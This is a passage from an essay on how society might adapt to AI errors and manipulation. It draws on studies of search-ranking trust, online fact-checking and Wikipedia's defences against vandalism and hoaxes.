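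Adaptation can interrupt the harm at three points. The paper illustrates them with spear phishing, in which criminals send scam emails tailored to a particular person. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or more expensive, for instance by keeping staff contact details out of criminals' reach. *Defence* makes an attack less likely to succeed, through staff training, warnings and limits on who can open sensitive files. *Remedy* reduces the damage after a successful attack. For example, a company could keep some misleading documents on its servers so that thieves can't rely on what they steal.

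The scheme also fits the invented court cases. Fining a lawyer who files one is avoidance, because the threat of a fine makes other lawyers check their citations. Having a clerk look up every citation is defence, and reopening a judgment based on a fake case is remedy. In the formula for harm, avoidance lowers the number of errors that people put to use, defence lowers the share of those that cause harm, and remedy lowers the damage from each.

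Bernardi and colleagues accept that some adaptation happens spontaneously but say it usually benefits from planning. Speed limits and safety campaigns, along with greater caution by pedestrians, helped reduce pedestrian deaths in Britain. Measures against smoking came decades after its dangers were common knowledge. These examples support the view that planning helps, but they don't show how well people would have adapted without it. Simon and Altay also credit education and regulation, so they disagree with Bernardi and colleagues mainly about whether such measures will come in time without a special effort.

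Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle in which society identifies a risk, finds and assesses possible responses, puts the best ones into practice, and measures whether they work. They call the capacity to keep doing this resilience. AI makes the cycle harder because it changes quickly, its effects may be very large, and the path from an AI system to a harm is often indirect. Bernardi and colleagues offer their measures as illustrations and don't claim that any particular one would succeed.

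Most respondents to a 2026 expert survey also wanted institutions to lead, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026). In *Epistemic Vigilance*, the center's collection of essays by respondents, Dino Osmanagić reports that some teams at the hackathons he co-organises questioned what AI told them, while others used it as a shortcut and struggled when it hallucinated. He found it easier to teach people how to write prompts than when to distrust the answers. These are opinions and observations rather than measurements, but they suggest that experience with AI doesn't make everyone careful.

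### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains where some of the time needed for planned adaptation could come from. She is replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding models and adding safeguards. Toner objects that once somebody reaches a given level of AI capability, matching it quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later.

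Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly argues that nuclear controls were costly but somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

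An adaptation buffer is the time between a clear warning that a dangerous capability is coming and the point when bad actors can easily get it. Society can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access or by forecasting the capability earlier. Suppose the warning comes 18 months before wide access, but hospitals need 24 months to secure their computers. Delaying access by three months and getting the warning three months earlier would close the gap. During the buffer, defenders can use the most advanced models to find and fix weaknesses.

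The idea applies better to manipulation than to ordinary errors. A propagandist may have to wait for a cheap copy of the best model, but a hallucination can reach the public on the day a product launches. The closest equivalent for errors is staged release, which Bernardi and colleagues recommend. The company releases a new system to a few people first, then gradually to more, so that others have time to find its faults.

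Toner doesn't promise that the buffers will be long enough, and is pessimistic about cases where several new threats arrive within a few years. The argument also leaves out the risk of losing control of AI. Toner too thinks the historical analogy may fail for that risk, because people have long experience of powerful tools in the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than themselves.

### How neglected is resilience?

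Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but they think human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want to find out whether trials can safely become faster, and they think institutions in general are a source of stability but need serious reform. They include alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, among the defences against AI risk, but they want resilience to become central and call it the most neglected component.

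Two of the three had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). That comparison gives some reason to expect gradual change, but organisations that change slowly also build defences slowly. People can ask a chatbot about their symptoms without any change at a hospital. In a 2025 survey that Shao cites, 46% of Americans said they used AI tools to look for information. Errors in chatbot answers can therefore spread much faster than the institutional changes that would contain them.

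Resilience may be less neglected than it was. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to making society more resilient as AI spreads, though a commitment isn't yet a working defence. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. A similar figure for AI would help show how neglected resilience is. So would assessments of each country's vulnerability and resilience, for which the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a method.

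### Where the three positions part

Some people expect adaptation to happen as it did before, critics think AI is different from earlier tools, and others argue that adaptation should be planned. These three groups disagree on four points that evidence could help settle.

People who expect users to adapt to AI errors and people who think adaptation has to be planned disagree about whether users learned anything in the earlier cases. Researchers could test this only by measuring people's judgment without the help of filters. If ordinary users got better at recognising bad search results or scam emails through experience alone, that would support the expectation that they will adapt again. If losses fell only after companies or governments intervened, the advocates of planning would have the better case. Even if users never learned, that wouldn't prove that AI is different, because past adaptation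 could have depended on institutions that still work. Critics who say AI is different would need to show that people's old skills or institutions relied on something AI removes.

Checking is keeping pace if the backlog and the time it takes to correct an error don't grow as the volume of text does. The number of errors caught can rise even while checkers fall further behind. If checkers keep up using ordinary tools and budgets, the optimists are right about scale. If they keep up only where someone pays for extra staff or enforces new rules, adaptation has to be built. A backlog that grows even at well-funded institutions would support the critics.

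Resolving the dispute over fluency requires experiments in which the researchers know which answers are false, since users can't report the errors they miss. If people noticed fluent errors without a warning and improved with practice, that would support the optimists. If they did so only with training or a better interface, that would support deliberate investment in such measures. The critics' case would be strongest if people still missed the errors after both, particularly if they also became more confident.

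Agency raises separate questions about persuasion and action. To test persuasion, researchers could present the same false claim on a fixed page and in a conversation. Similar effects would suggest that older defences still apply. A stronger effect in conversation would support the critics, unless limits on memory or personalisation removed the difference. The test for action is whether people can detect and reverse an AI system's mistakes before the damage becomes permanent. Agency changes little if existing controls are enough for this. If people need new permissions, logs and human approvals, the advocates of planning are right, and if serious mistakes still get past those controls, the analogy with older tools fails.

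## Whether users learned to judge search rankings

Researchers can measure how well people judge search results by secretly putting the results in the wrong order. If people still click the first result instead of a better one further down, they are relying on the ranking rather than their own judgment. Ranking is a search engine's main filter, so these experiments show what users can do when it fails. The earliest date from the mid-2000s, so in principle enough time has passed to see whether experience has improved people's judgment.

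### Pages in the wrong order

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) tracked the eye movements of American college students during ten search tasks. One group saw Google's results in the normal order, another saw the first two swapped, and a third saw all ten in reverse order. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when their summaries were less relevant to the task. Those who got a worse page examined it more closely but succeeded less often.

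In *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, Guan and Cutrell moved the best result to different positions and watched 18 people search. The best result got 84% of clicks when it was first, but only about 11% when it was eighth. Many people never looked that far down, which explains only part of the drop. When the task was to find a piece of information and the best result was fourth, 89% of participants looked at it but only 17% clicked it.

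Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, suggest that people may click high-ranked results because they stop at the first one that seems good enough, rather than because they trust the search engine. They gave 30 science students in Dublin an imitation of Google that sometimes reversed the order of its results. Google's top result drew 70% of first clicks in its usual place and 10% at the bottom of the page. The tenth result went from 2% to 41% when it moved to the top. If people are saving effort rather than trusting Google, they may have little reason to change, because a wrong click usually wastes only a few seconds.

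Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated Pan's experiment in April 2016 with 25 students at a German university (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*). Students who saw the results in reverse order spent 37.6 seconds per task looking at the page, compared with 16.5 seconds for the normal order. The result Google ranked first got about 80% of first clicks when it appeared at the top and about 50% when it appeared at the bottom. Position had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance had much more influence on what they clicked.

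The three researchers offer two explanations. Searchers may have become more capable in the intervening decade, or these students may have been unusually good, since most were studying library and information science or a related field and may have taken courses on web searching. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the country, the students and the tasks all changed along with the year. To show learning over time, researchers would have to give the same test to comparable people at different dates. Each condition also had only about eight students, so one very careful student could account for about an eighth of its data.

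The two teams also measured relevance differently. Pan and colleagues used five outside judges, while the German students rated the results themselves after each task. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this an improvement, and it does capture what the searcher thought. But someone who has just clicked a link has a reason to call it relevant, so clicks could match the relevance ratings more closely even if users' judgment had not improved.

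The 50% in Germany and the 10% in Dublin are also hard to compare, because the Dublin students were looking up facts, while half of the German tasks asked for a particular page, such as a zoo's website. Guan and Cutrell found that such pages are easier to recognise. With the right result in eighth place, 22% of their participants clicked it when they wanted a particular site, and nobody did when they wanted information.

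Clicks may not say much about belief in any case. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024), in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, showed 3,196 people search results about Covid-19 in random order. People clicked higher results more often but didn't rate them as more trustworthy, and they distrusted false results even at or near the top. The paper calls Pan's title misleading, because trusting Google to put relevant pages first is different from trusting what those pages say. (It also cites the German replication as evidence that rank outweighs relevance in clicks, which is the opposite of what the replication reported.)

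This is good news about users, but some of the false results were probably easy to spot. In the first of the three experiments, the false results came from social media and made extreme claims about vaccines. Without an earlier measurement of the same kind, nobody can tell whether users learned this scepticism from years of searching or already had it.

### Rankings and voting preferences

A ranking can mislead people even when every page in it is genuine. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested this in five experiments in a 2015 paper, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate. The participants in the first four were Americans who knew almost nothing about Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election. They said how they would vote, spent up to 15 minutes with an imitation search engine, and then said again how they would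 vote. Everyone had access to the same 30 pages, but the order favoured Gillard for one group, Abbott for another and neither for a control group.

One of these experiments had 2,100 participants, and the biased rankings increased the number who chose the favoured candidate by 37.1%. In three smaller experiments in San Diego, the increases ranged from 36.7% to 63.3%. The increase was 10.6% in the fifth experiment, in which 2,150 undecided voters in India searched for information about three real candidates during the 2014 general election.

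Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, argues that these percentages exaggerate the effect. They combine the gains of all the candidates, although a real manipulator would favour only one, and they don't account for the control group. The raw numbers from the large experiment allow a fairer calculation. Of the 1,400 people who saw a biased list, 701 supported the candidate it favoured before searching and 961 did afterwards. The gain of 260 people is 37.1% of 701, but 18.6% of everyone who saw a biased list. Gillard also gained about 6 percentage points in the control group, presumably because the pages made her look better. If we adjust for that gain, the biased lists moved voters by about 18 points towards Gillard and about 19 towards Abbott, which is half the published figure but still a large effect.

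Zweig's recalculation for the Indian voters gives a shift of 2% to 4% of all participants, depending on the candidate. This experiment had no control group, so some of those voters may have changed their preferences anyway. Zweig also rejects Epstein's often repeated claim that rankings can shift up to 80% of voters in some groups. That figure comes from one subgroup, moderate Republicans in the American experiment, though Zweig mistakenly places it in India. Anyone who checks enough subgroups will find an extreme result by chance.

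The Indian voters resisted the biased rankings much better than the Americans did. Awareness of the bias doesn't explain this, since only 10 of the 2,150 Indian voters showed any. But they knew the candidates well, and the ongoing campaign gave them plenty of other information. In the large American experiment, the 120 people who noticed the bias shifted at least as much as the rest, although that group is too small to show whether noticing helps.

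*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) found that a ranking's bias predicted changes in people's opinions only when they clicked through to the articles. This suggests that opinions change mostly because of the articles people read, and that the ranking determines which articles those are.

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, report similar shifts, of 17.8% to 30.9%, in views on artificial intelligence, fracking and whether people are born gay. These results provide little evidence about whether users have learned since 2015, because they recruited participants for at least two of the three experiments in March 2016. They also excluded anyone with strong views on the topic, so the results apply to people who had not yet made up their minds.

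### Searching to check a news story

Teachers, governments and social media companies have long advised people to search online when a story looks doubtful. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments that tested this advice with popular news articles, most of them only a day or two old. Six professional fact-checkers rated the articles during the same period, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as the truth. Searching made people more likely to believe false stories in all five experiments.

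| Experiment | Change in belief in false stories (percentage points) | Change in belief in true stories (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. As in 2, with the articles months old | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As in 2, Covid-19 articles only | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Separate groups, with Google results recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

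In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called a story false changed their verdict to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed theirs to false. The effect was still present several months later, when fact-checks should have been easier to find.

Searching also raised belief in true stories (right-hand column). This increase was larger than the increase for false stories in the first and fifth experiments and smaller in the other three. So searching seems to make people more confident in whatever they look up, without reliably helping them tell true from false.

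The fifth experiment shows how this can happen. A browser extension recorded what Google returned, and 38% of people who searched for a false story saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% for true stories. The researchers attribute this to data voids, which are topics or search terms with little reliable material. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". None of the searches with "famine" alone returned an unreliable site, but 63% of those with "engineered famine" did, because reliable outlets don't use the phrase. Publishers of false stories can create a data void on purpose by inventing a phrase and encouraging readers to search for it.

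Careless searching increased people's exposure to unreliable sites. When people pasted in the headline or web address of a false story, 77% of their searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. But only about 9% of searches were of this kind, so people had written their own queries in roughly three quarters of the searches that returned unreliable sites.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the fact-checkers, whose verdicts set the standard of truth, often disagreed with one another. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the false stories whose verdict would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their vote, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. Participants also searched because the researchers told them to, although people in the control group who searched unprompted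 showed a similar pattern. Because the researchers didn't randomly assign good or bad search results, the link between unreliable sites and false belief may partly reflect differences between people who found such sites and people who didn't.

Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, re-examined the search records from the fifth experiment and concluded that how people search matters more than whether they search. People who correctly rejected a false story made more queries on average than those who believed it (1.82 versus 1.53), and their queries shared fewer words with the headline. Later queries also tended to return better sources. The researchers then added prompts to the search page to encourage better queries, with limited success. Participants who read the search listings in full did seem to write better queries, probably because they picked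 up words that weren't in the article.

Searching can also work as teachers hope. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people who watched misleading videos found both the speakers and the content less credible after searching the web. Reliable material on Covid-19 was presumably easy to find by then. Aslett and colleagues' fourth experiment was also about Covid-19, but it used stories only a few days old.

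### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers search in a more disciplined way. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Wineburg and McGrew (2019) watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on the site and judged it by its design, name or references, all of which the owner controls. The fact-checkers soon left the site to find out what others said about the organisation behind it, a practice the researchers call lateral reading. They reached better conclusions in less time. The groups were small and differed in more than their reading habits, so the comparison is stronger evidence of what fact-checkers do than of why they do well.

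Growing up with search engines doesn't seem to teach this skill. In *Students' Civic Online Reasoning* (2021), Breakstone and colleagues gave 3,446 American high school students tasks to complete with a live internet connection. One task showed an anonymous video that claimed to prove voter fraud in the United States but had been filmed in Russia. Just over half of the students thought it was strong evidence, and three found out where it came from.

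Teaching improves students' judgments of online sources. In a 2022 field study of 499 high school students, Wineburg, Breakstone and their colleagues found that six lessons on lateral reading helped more than ordinary classes did. Project Information Literacy's *Information Literacy for Mortals*, written by an advocate of a similar method, also reports dramatic gains after a short course. Students learn to check whether other reliable outlets are reporting a story before taking on the harder question of whether it is plausible. Critics object that the researchers who design the lessons often design the tests too, and that students who know they are being tested may be more careful than they are at home.

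These results are compatible with those of Aslett and colleagues, who gave participants brief instructions to search but no training in choosing sources. Together, the studies suggest that people can learn to judge search results but rarely do so just by using a search engine. The improvement depended on someone designing a course and a school making time for it, so it was an institutional adaptation that worked through users.

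### How search engines fought manipulation

Search engines changed a great deal. Google's founders ranked pages partly by counting the links that pointed to them, on the theory that people link to pages they find useful. Website owners responded by buying links and building link farms, networks of sites that exist only to link to one another. Pranksters exploited the same weakness, a practice known as Google bombing. In 2003 bloggers began linking the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography, which soon became Google's top result for the phrase. In January 2007 Google changed its algorithm, and most such pranks stopped working for every user at once.

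Commercial manipulation was harder to stop because it was more profitable. In February 2011 the *New York Times* reported that the retailer J.C. Penney had spent months at or near the top of Google's results for words such as "dresses" and "bedding", helped by thousands of paid links on unrelated websites. Google's automatic defences missed the scheme through the Christmas shopping season, and Google demoted the retailer's pages only after the newspaper asked about them.

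Content farms got around the link problem by publishing huge numbers of cheap articles written to match popular searches. Google's Panda update, also in February 2011, lowered the ranking of such sites and noticeably changed the results of about 12% of American searches. The Penguin update of April 2012 targeted paid links and pages stuffed with keywords, and affected about 3% of searches in English. These are Google's own figures, and they count searches whose results changed, whether or not the results improved.

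Google also created a new kind of error when it began placing featured snippets, short extracts that directly answer a question, above the ordinary results. The seizure advice that omitted "Do not" was one of these snippets. In *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) found that users tended to adopt a snippet's position on debated topics such as school uniforms, and used its reasoning.

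Data voids are a different problem, because a search engine can't promote a reliable page that nobody has written. Google has tried putting a warning above the results when it finds no credible information. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested similar banners and found that a warning about unreliable sources made people trust accurate results less. They couldn't establish whether it also reduced trust in false results. If such warnings mostly make people doubt results in general, they could add to the harm they are meant to reduce.

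It is uncertain whether this work kept search results good. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff and colleagues (2024) tracked the results of 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Higher-ranked pages tended to show more signs of optimisation for search engines, more affiliate links (which pay the site when a reader buys something) and simpler, more repetitive text. Google's updates reduced spam, but mostly for a short time. Its results still improved somewhat over the year.

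The study can't show whether search was better ten years earlier, and product reviews attract more spam than most topics because spammers can make money from them. In March 2024 Google announced new rules against mass-produced pages, and it later said that its changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. Outsiders can't check that number. The public record does support the conclusion that, over a long period, manipulators adjusted to each defence and Google had to keep developing new ones.

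### What limited the harm

Nobody has measured how much each feature of search contributed, but the history suggests that four mattered. Central control was probably the most important. When Google changed its ranking, it protected users without their having to learn anything, even those who had never heard of link farms. AI companies have the same power when they update a chatbot that millions of people use. But central control also means that a mistake in the ranking reaches everyone.

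Google had a commercial reason to use this power, because people who keep getting useless results may try another search engine, and advertisers follow them. But many content farms earned their money from advertisements that Google placed on their pages, so Google also profited from some of the material it was trying to demote. The commercial incentive is also weaker for errors that users don't notice, such as a false news story that a searcher believes.

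Click data has the same limitation. Search engines use clicks to adjust their rankings, so millions of users can help correct an error without meaning to. But Guan and Cutrell's participants clicked the first result 46% of the time when the right one was in fourth place or lower. A search engine that counted those clicks as a sign of quality would rate the first result as a good one. Keane, O'Brien and Smyth warn that an early favourite could stay on top this way, because its position attracts the clicks that keep it there. Clicks are therefore a poor measure of quality unless the search engine corrects for position.

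The last feature is that a page of results shows several sources at once. When the order of Google's results was reversed, the German students could still find the best one because it was on the page. Lateral reading and rewording a query also depend on having other sources. This protection fails in a data void, where ten links repeating the same false story look like confirmation. An AI summary above the links also weakens it, and readers who stop at the summary provide no clicks to show which source was better.

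## How Wikipedia contained vandalism and which falsehoods survived

Anyone can check how well Wikipedia's defences work, whereas outsiders have to rely on what Google says about its own. Wikipedia saves every version of every article, so researchers can see when someone added a falsehood, who removed it and how long it stayed up. The records also cover several periods in 2011 when Wikipedia's main automatic defence stopped working.

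### From the edit filter to the block

Wikipedia's edit filter first checks every edit for patterns typical of vandalism, such as common obscenities, and can reject an edit before any reader sees it. West, Kannan and Lee (2010) noticed in *Detecting Wikipedia Vandalism via Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Revision Metadata* that people had fewer bad edits to undo from mid-2009, and thought the new filter was probably why.

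ClueBot NG, a program that volunteers launched in 2010, examines the edits that get through. It learned from a large collection of edits that people had sorted into vandalism and constructive work. The bot estimates how strongly each added word suggests vandalism, combines these estimates with other statistics about the edit, and produces a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the bot reverts the edit, restoring the previous version of the page, usually within seconds. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot's own page, it catches about 40% of all vandalism, while earlier bots that relied on simple rules and lists of forbidden words caught 5% to 10%.

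The bot could catch more vandalism if its operators let it wrongly flag more good edits. They set the maximum percentage of good edits it may wrongly flag, and that determines its threshold. The limit is now 0.1%. At the old limit of 0.25%, the bot caught about 55% of vandalism. If 5,000 of 100,000 edits were vandalism, the bot would catch 750 more of them at the old limit than at the current one, but it could also undo about 140 more good edits. The operators preferred to leave those 750 to people.

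Human patrollers watch a list of recent changes, often with software that helps them find and undo suspicious edits. West and colleagues studied edits that trusted users had undone with a one-click tool called rollback, excluding those undone by bots. The median time from edit to rollback was about 80 seconds. Other patrollers check new articles. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, found that these patrollers reached 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day.

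Watchlists let any registered editor follow pages and see when they change. This is slower than patrolling but brings in people who know the subject. Someone who has read three biographies of a general may notice a wrong date that a patroller would miss, but only when they next check their watchlist, and some pages have no watchers.

Administrators can also prevent damage by protecting a page or blocking an editor. Semi-protection limits editing to accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits, and full protection limits it to administrators. In 2006 the comedian Stephen Colbert encouraged television viewers to vandalise the article on elephants, and administrators protected many elephant-related pages. A block stops one person from editing, for a few hours or indefinitely, usually after a series of warnings. Blocks are well suited to vandals, who tend to work in sprees. When West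 and colleagues found an earlier offence by the same editor, it had typically happened within about the previous four hours.

### The ClueBot NG outages

In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG went down four times, for days or weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used the outages as a natural experiment to test a claim from Geiger's earlier papers that bots were critical to keeping Wikipedia running. Vandals had no obvious reason to change their behaviour when the bot stopped, so any change in the speed of repair was probably due to its absence.

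While the bot was down, the time it took to revert a bad edit almost doubled. People reverted a smaller share of edits during the outages, but they or others reverted more later, and eventually the usual proportion had been reverted. The Signpost's *WikiSym 2013 retrospective* (2013), from Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, adds that bots make the vast majority of their reverts within a minute of the edit and that no other tool made these early reverts during the outages.

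Wikipedia therefore depended on automation for speed, but it could remove the damage without it because patrollers, watchers and passing readers could still find bad edits that the bot missed. The delay mattered because a false sentence that stays up twice as long reaches roughly twice as many people. The outages also don't show whether volunteers would have kept up the extra work for a year.

Since people eventually found the usual proportion of the damage, the bot seems mainly to have removed vandalism that they would have caught anyway. This makes sense because the bot learned from human judgments. If patrollers mistake a careful falsehood for a good edit, the bot's examples will contain the same mistake. The bot and the patrollers therefore probably tend to miss the same subtle falsehoods, so having both adds less protection against these than against obscenities.

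### How long vandalism lasted

Viégas, Wattenberg and Dave (2004), in *Studying Cooperation and Conflict between Authors with history flow Visualizations*, analysed Wikipedia's history up to May 2003, years before ClueBot NG. They counted 3,574 mass deletions, in which someone removed at least 90% of a page. Half of these lasted less than 2.8 minutes, but the mean was 7.7 days. An almost empty page is about the easiest kind of damage to notice, and some of these pages still stayed that way for a very long time. (Some of the deletions were well meant, but the same gap appeared in 47 that were plainly malicious, which had a median of 1.7 minutes and a mean of 1.8 days.)

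The median lifespan of false edits doesn't show how long the longest-lasting ones survive. Suppose five false edits last 1 minute, 2 minutes, 4 minutes, 10 minutes and 100 days. The median is 4 minutes, and it would still be 4 minutes if the last edit had survived for ten years. If the page gets one reader an hour, about 2,400 people see the 100-day edit, while probably nobody sees the other four.

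For a 2009 study in The Signpost, an editor called Aetheling opened 100 random Wikipedia articles, looked for the most recent vandalism in each, and found 25 cases. Others had already repaired 23 of them, in a median time of four minutes. The mean was about five days, because one edit lasted 106 days and made up 89% of the total time. Nobody had repaired the other two cases until Aetheling found them. Including them raises the median only to five minutes, however long they had been there. Most of the vandals seemed to be teenagers fooling around, but a few had made small, plausible changes, such as misspelling an obscure name or changing a place's location.

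Aetheling had found medians of six and five minutes in the two previous years and took the trend as a sign of improvement, but a one-minute difference means little in samples of this size. Readers of the study also pointed out two biases. Random articles are usually obscure, and repairs to them are probably slower than on the busy pages that attract most vandalism. But looking only at the latest vandalism misses older falsehoods that remain in the article.

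The harm from vandalism depends more on how many people see it than on how long it stays up. Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, estimated how many times people viewed each version of each article between September 2002 and October 2006. Of 51 billion views, 188 million were of damaged pages, or about 1 in 270. By October 2006 the share had risen to about 1 in 150. Editors repaired 42% of the damage before more than about one reader had seen it, but 11% of incidents lasted for over 100 views, and 1,260 incidents lasted for over 10,000.

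In early 2006 somebody deleted all the text of the article "Message", and it stayed blank for 35 hours and about 120,000 views. Any of those visitors could have restored it, but Priedhorsky and colleagues suggest that they may not have included any Wikipedia editors. If so, the damage lasted because the people who usually made repairs didn't see it.

Most damage was unlikely to fool anybody. In a sample of 308 incidents, 53% involved nonsense and 28% offensive material, while 20% contained misinformation. If misinformation was viewed as often as other damage, a reader in October 2006 would have met it about once in 750 page views. The true rate could be higher, because the method counts only damage that somebody later reverted with a comment suggesting a repair. Misinformation was hard to identify even for people looking for it. Of the 62 incidents that at least two of three judges classed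 as misinformation, all three agreed on only 28.

The share of damaged views grew roughly exponentially until mid-2006, then fell sharply when the first repair bots came into wide use. Priedhorsky and colleagues thought it was too early to say whether the improvement would last, and nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for later years. In a mailing list discussion in January 2021, Halfaker said he had wanted to extend the analysis beyond 2007, but he had not done so. WSC, another contributor, remarked that adolescent vandalism had proved so predictable that handling it was mostly automated.

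### Hoaxes and the readers who judged them

A hoax article describes a person, event or thing that doesn't exist. Kumar and colleagues studied 21,218 hoax articles that editors of the English Wikipedia had flagged and deleted. Patrollers caught most of them immediately but caught the rest much more slowly.

| Time since a patroller checked the article | Hoaxes that nobody had flagged yet |
|---|---|
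| 1 hour | 10% |
| 1 day | 8% |
| 1 week | 6% |
| 1 month | 4% |
| 1 year | about 1% |

A hoax that lasted a day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. Patrollers check a new article closely once. After that, a hoax is found only if a sceptical reader or editor happens to visit it. Most surviving hoaxes had few readers, but 24 got more than 10,000 views each.

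One article described an invented war, the Bicholim conflict, in such convincing detail that editors gave it "good article" status, a mark of quality. It kept that status for five years before an editor discovered the hoax in 2012. Another hoax invented an Aboriginal god named Jar'Edo Wens. By the time editors found it in 2015, at least one nonfiction book had presented him as a real deity.

These survival figures cover only the hoaxes that somebody caught. When Kumar and colleagues ran their own detection program on Wikipedia's history, it flagged an article about a supposed popcorn entrepreneur named Steve Moertel that had been there for almost seven years. The data also leave out false statements in otherwise accurate articles, because editors had no standard way to label them. These may well be the more serious problem, since a reader has less reason to doubt a wrong sentence surrounded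 by correct ones.

The same researchers showed paid online workers pairs of Wikipedia articles, one genuine and one a hoax that had survived on the site, and asked which was the hoax. The workers could read the articles but couldn't search the web or follow links. They were right 66% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The detection program got 86% of the same pairs right.

The workers tended to suspect short articles with few links, although the hoaxes in the test were usually longer than the genuine articles. They were relying on polish, which a hoaxer can imitate in an afternoon. The program did better because it had other evidence, such as what else the author had written and whether other articles had already mentioned the subject. When the researchers restricted it to an article's length, links and formatting, it was right only 47% of the time. They had matched the two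 groups of articles on these features, so a score near chance was to be expected.

This experiment, run about fifteen years after Wikipedia began, gives little evidence that readers had learned to spot a well-made hoax from the page alone. They may have improved somewhat, but nobody had given readers a similar test in 2001 for comparison. The experiment also removed the tools that a careful reader would use, though Kumar and colleagues suspect that most people don't use them in casual reading.

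### Two verdicts in 2005

The false claim about John Seigenthaler and the Kennedy assassinations stayed on Wikipedia for four months because it was the kind of falsehood that the site's defences handle worst. It contained no obscenities, few people visited the page, and readers had to know something about Seigenthaler to see that it was wrong. His friend Victor S. Johnson Jr. eventually noticed it. Answers.com and Reference.com had copied the article automatically, and they still showed the false version for three weeks after Wikipedia corrected it.

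Seigenthaler described the experience in *USA Today* that November, and Wikipedia responded within weeks. It stopped unregistered users from creating articles, though they could still edit existing ones. It also adopted a stricter policy for biographies of living people, which tells editors to immediately remove damaging claims that lack a good source. The restriction on new articles made it slightly harder to post an anonymous hoax, but the biography policy probably mattered more, because an editor who doubted a claim could now delete it without proving it false.

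In December the journal *Nature* published a result much more favorable to Wikipedia. It had asked experts to review 42 pairs of science entries from Wikipedia and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without telling them which was which. They found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia, about four per entry, and 123 in Britannica, about three per entry. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia.

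Britannica demanded a retraction in March 2006. It complained that reviewers had sometimes seen only extracts, or passages stitched together from several articles, that some of the text came from its yearbook or student edition, and that *Nature* hadn't verified the errors the reviewers reported. It also pointed out that Wikipedia had about a third more errors even by *Nature*'s count. *Nature* refused to retract and replied that the reviewers had judged both encyclopedias blind. Some of Britannica's complaints were fair, but blind reviewing makes it unlikely that careless reviewers favoured Wikipedia.

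*Nature*'s comparison has little to do with vandalism. At the rates that Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated, 42 pages opened at random would most likely include no damaged page. *Nature* measured the quality of science articles that had been through ordinary editing, and this was already fairly good before Wikipedia had ClueBot NG, the edit filter or an organised patrol of new pages. So for science, at least, part of the alarm about Wikipedia was exaggerated, and its later good reputation isn't all evidence of adaptation. The record on vandalism is stronger evidence, because the damage was real and growing and the defences demonstrably reduced it.

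### From classroom bans to a starting point

Teachers and librarians responded to Wikipedia's openness as much as to its measured accuracy. In 2007 a school librarian in New Jersey put up signs reading "Just Say No to Wikipedia". Michael Gorman, a former president of the American Library Association, compared a professor who encouraged students to use it to a dietician who recommends a steady diet of Big Macs. Other librarians used Wikipedia's flaws to teach students how to evaluate sources.

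The best-known ban on Wikipedia only barred students from citing it, which is narrower than its reputation suggests. The history department at Middlebury College in Vermont adopted the ban in early 2007, after several students made the same mistake about a seventeenth-century Japanese rebellion and their professor traced it to Wikipedia. The department told students they were responsible for any errors they copied from the site, but acknowledged that an article might lead them to a source they could cite.

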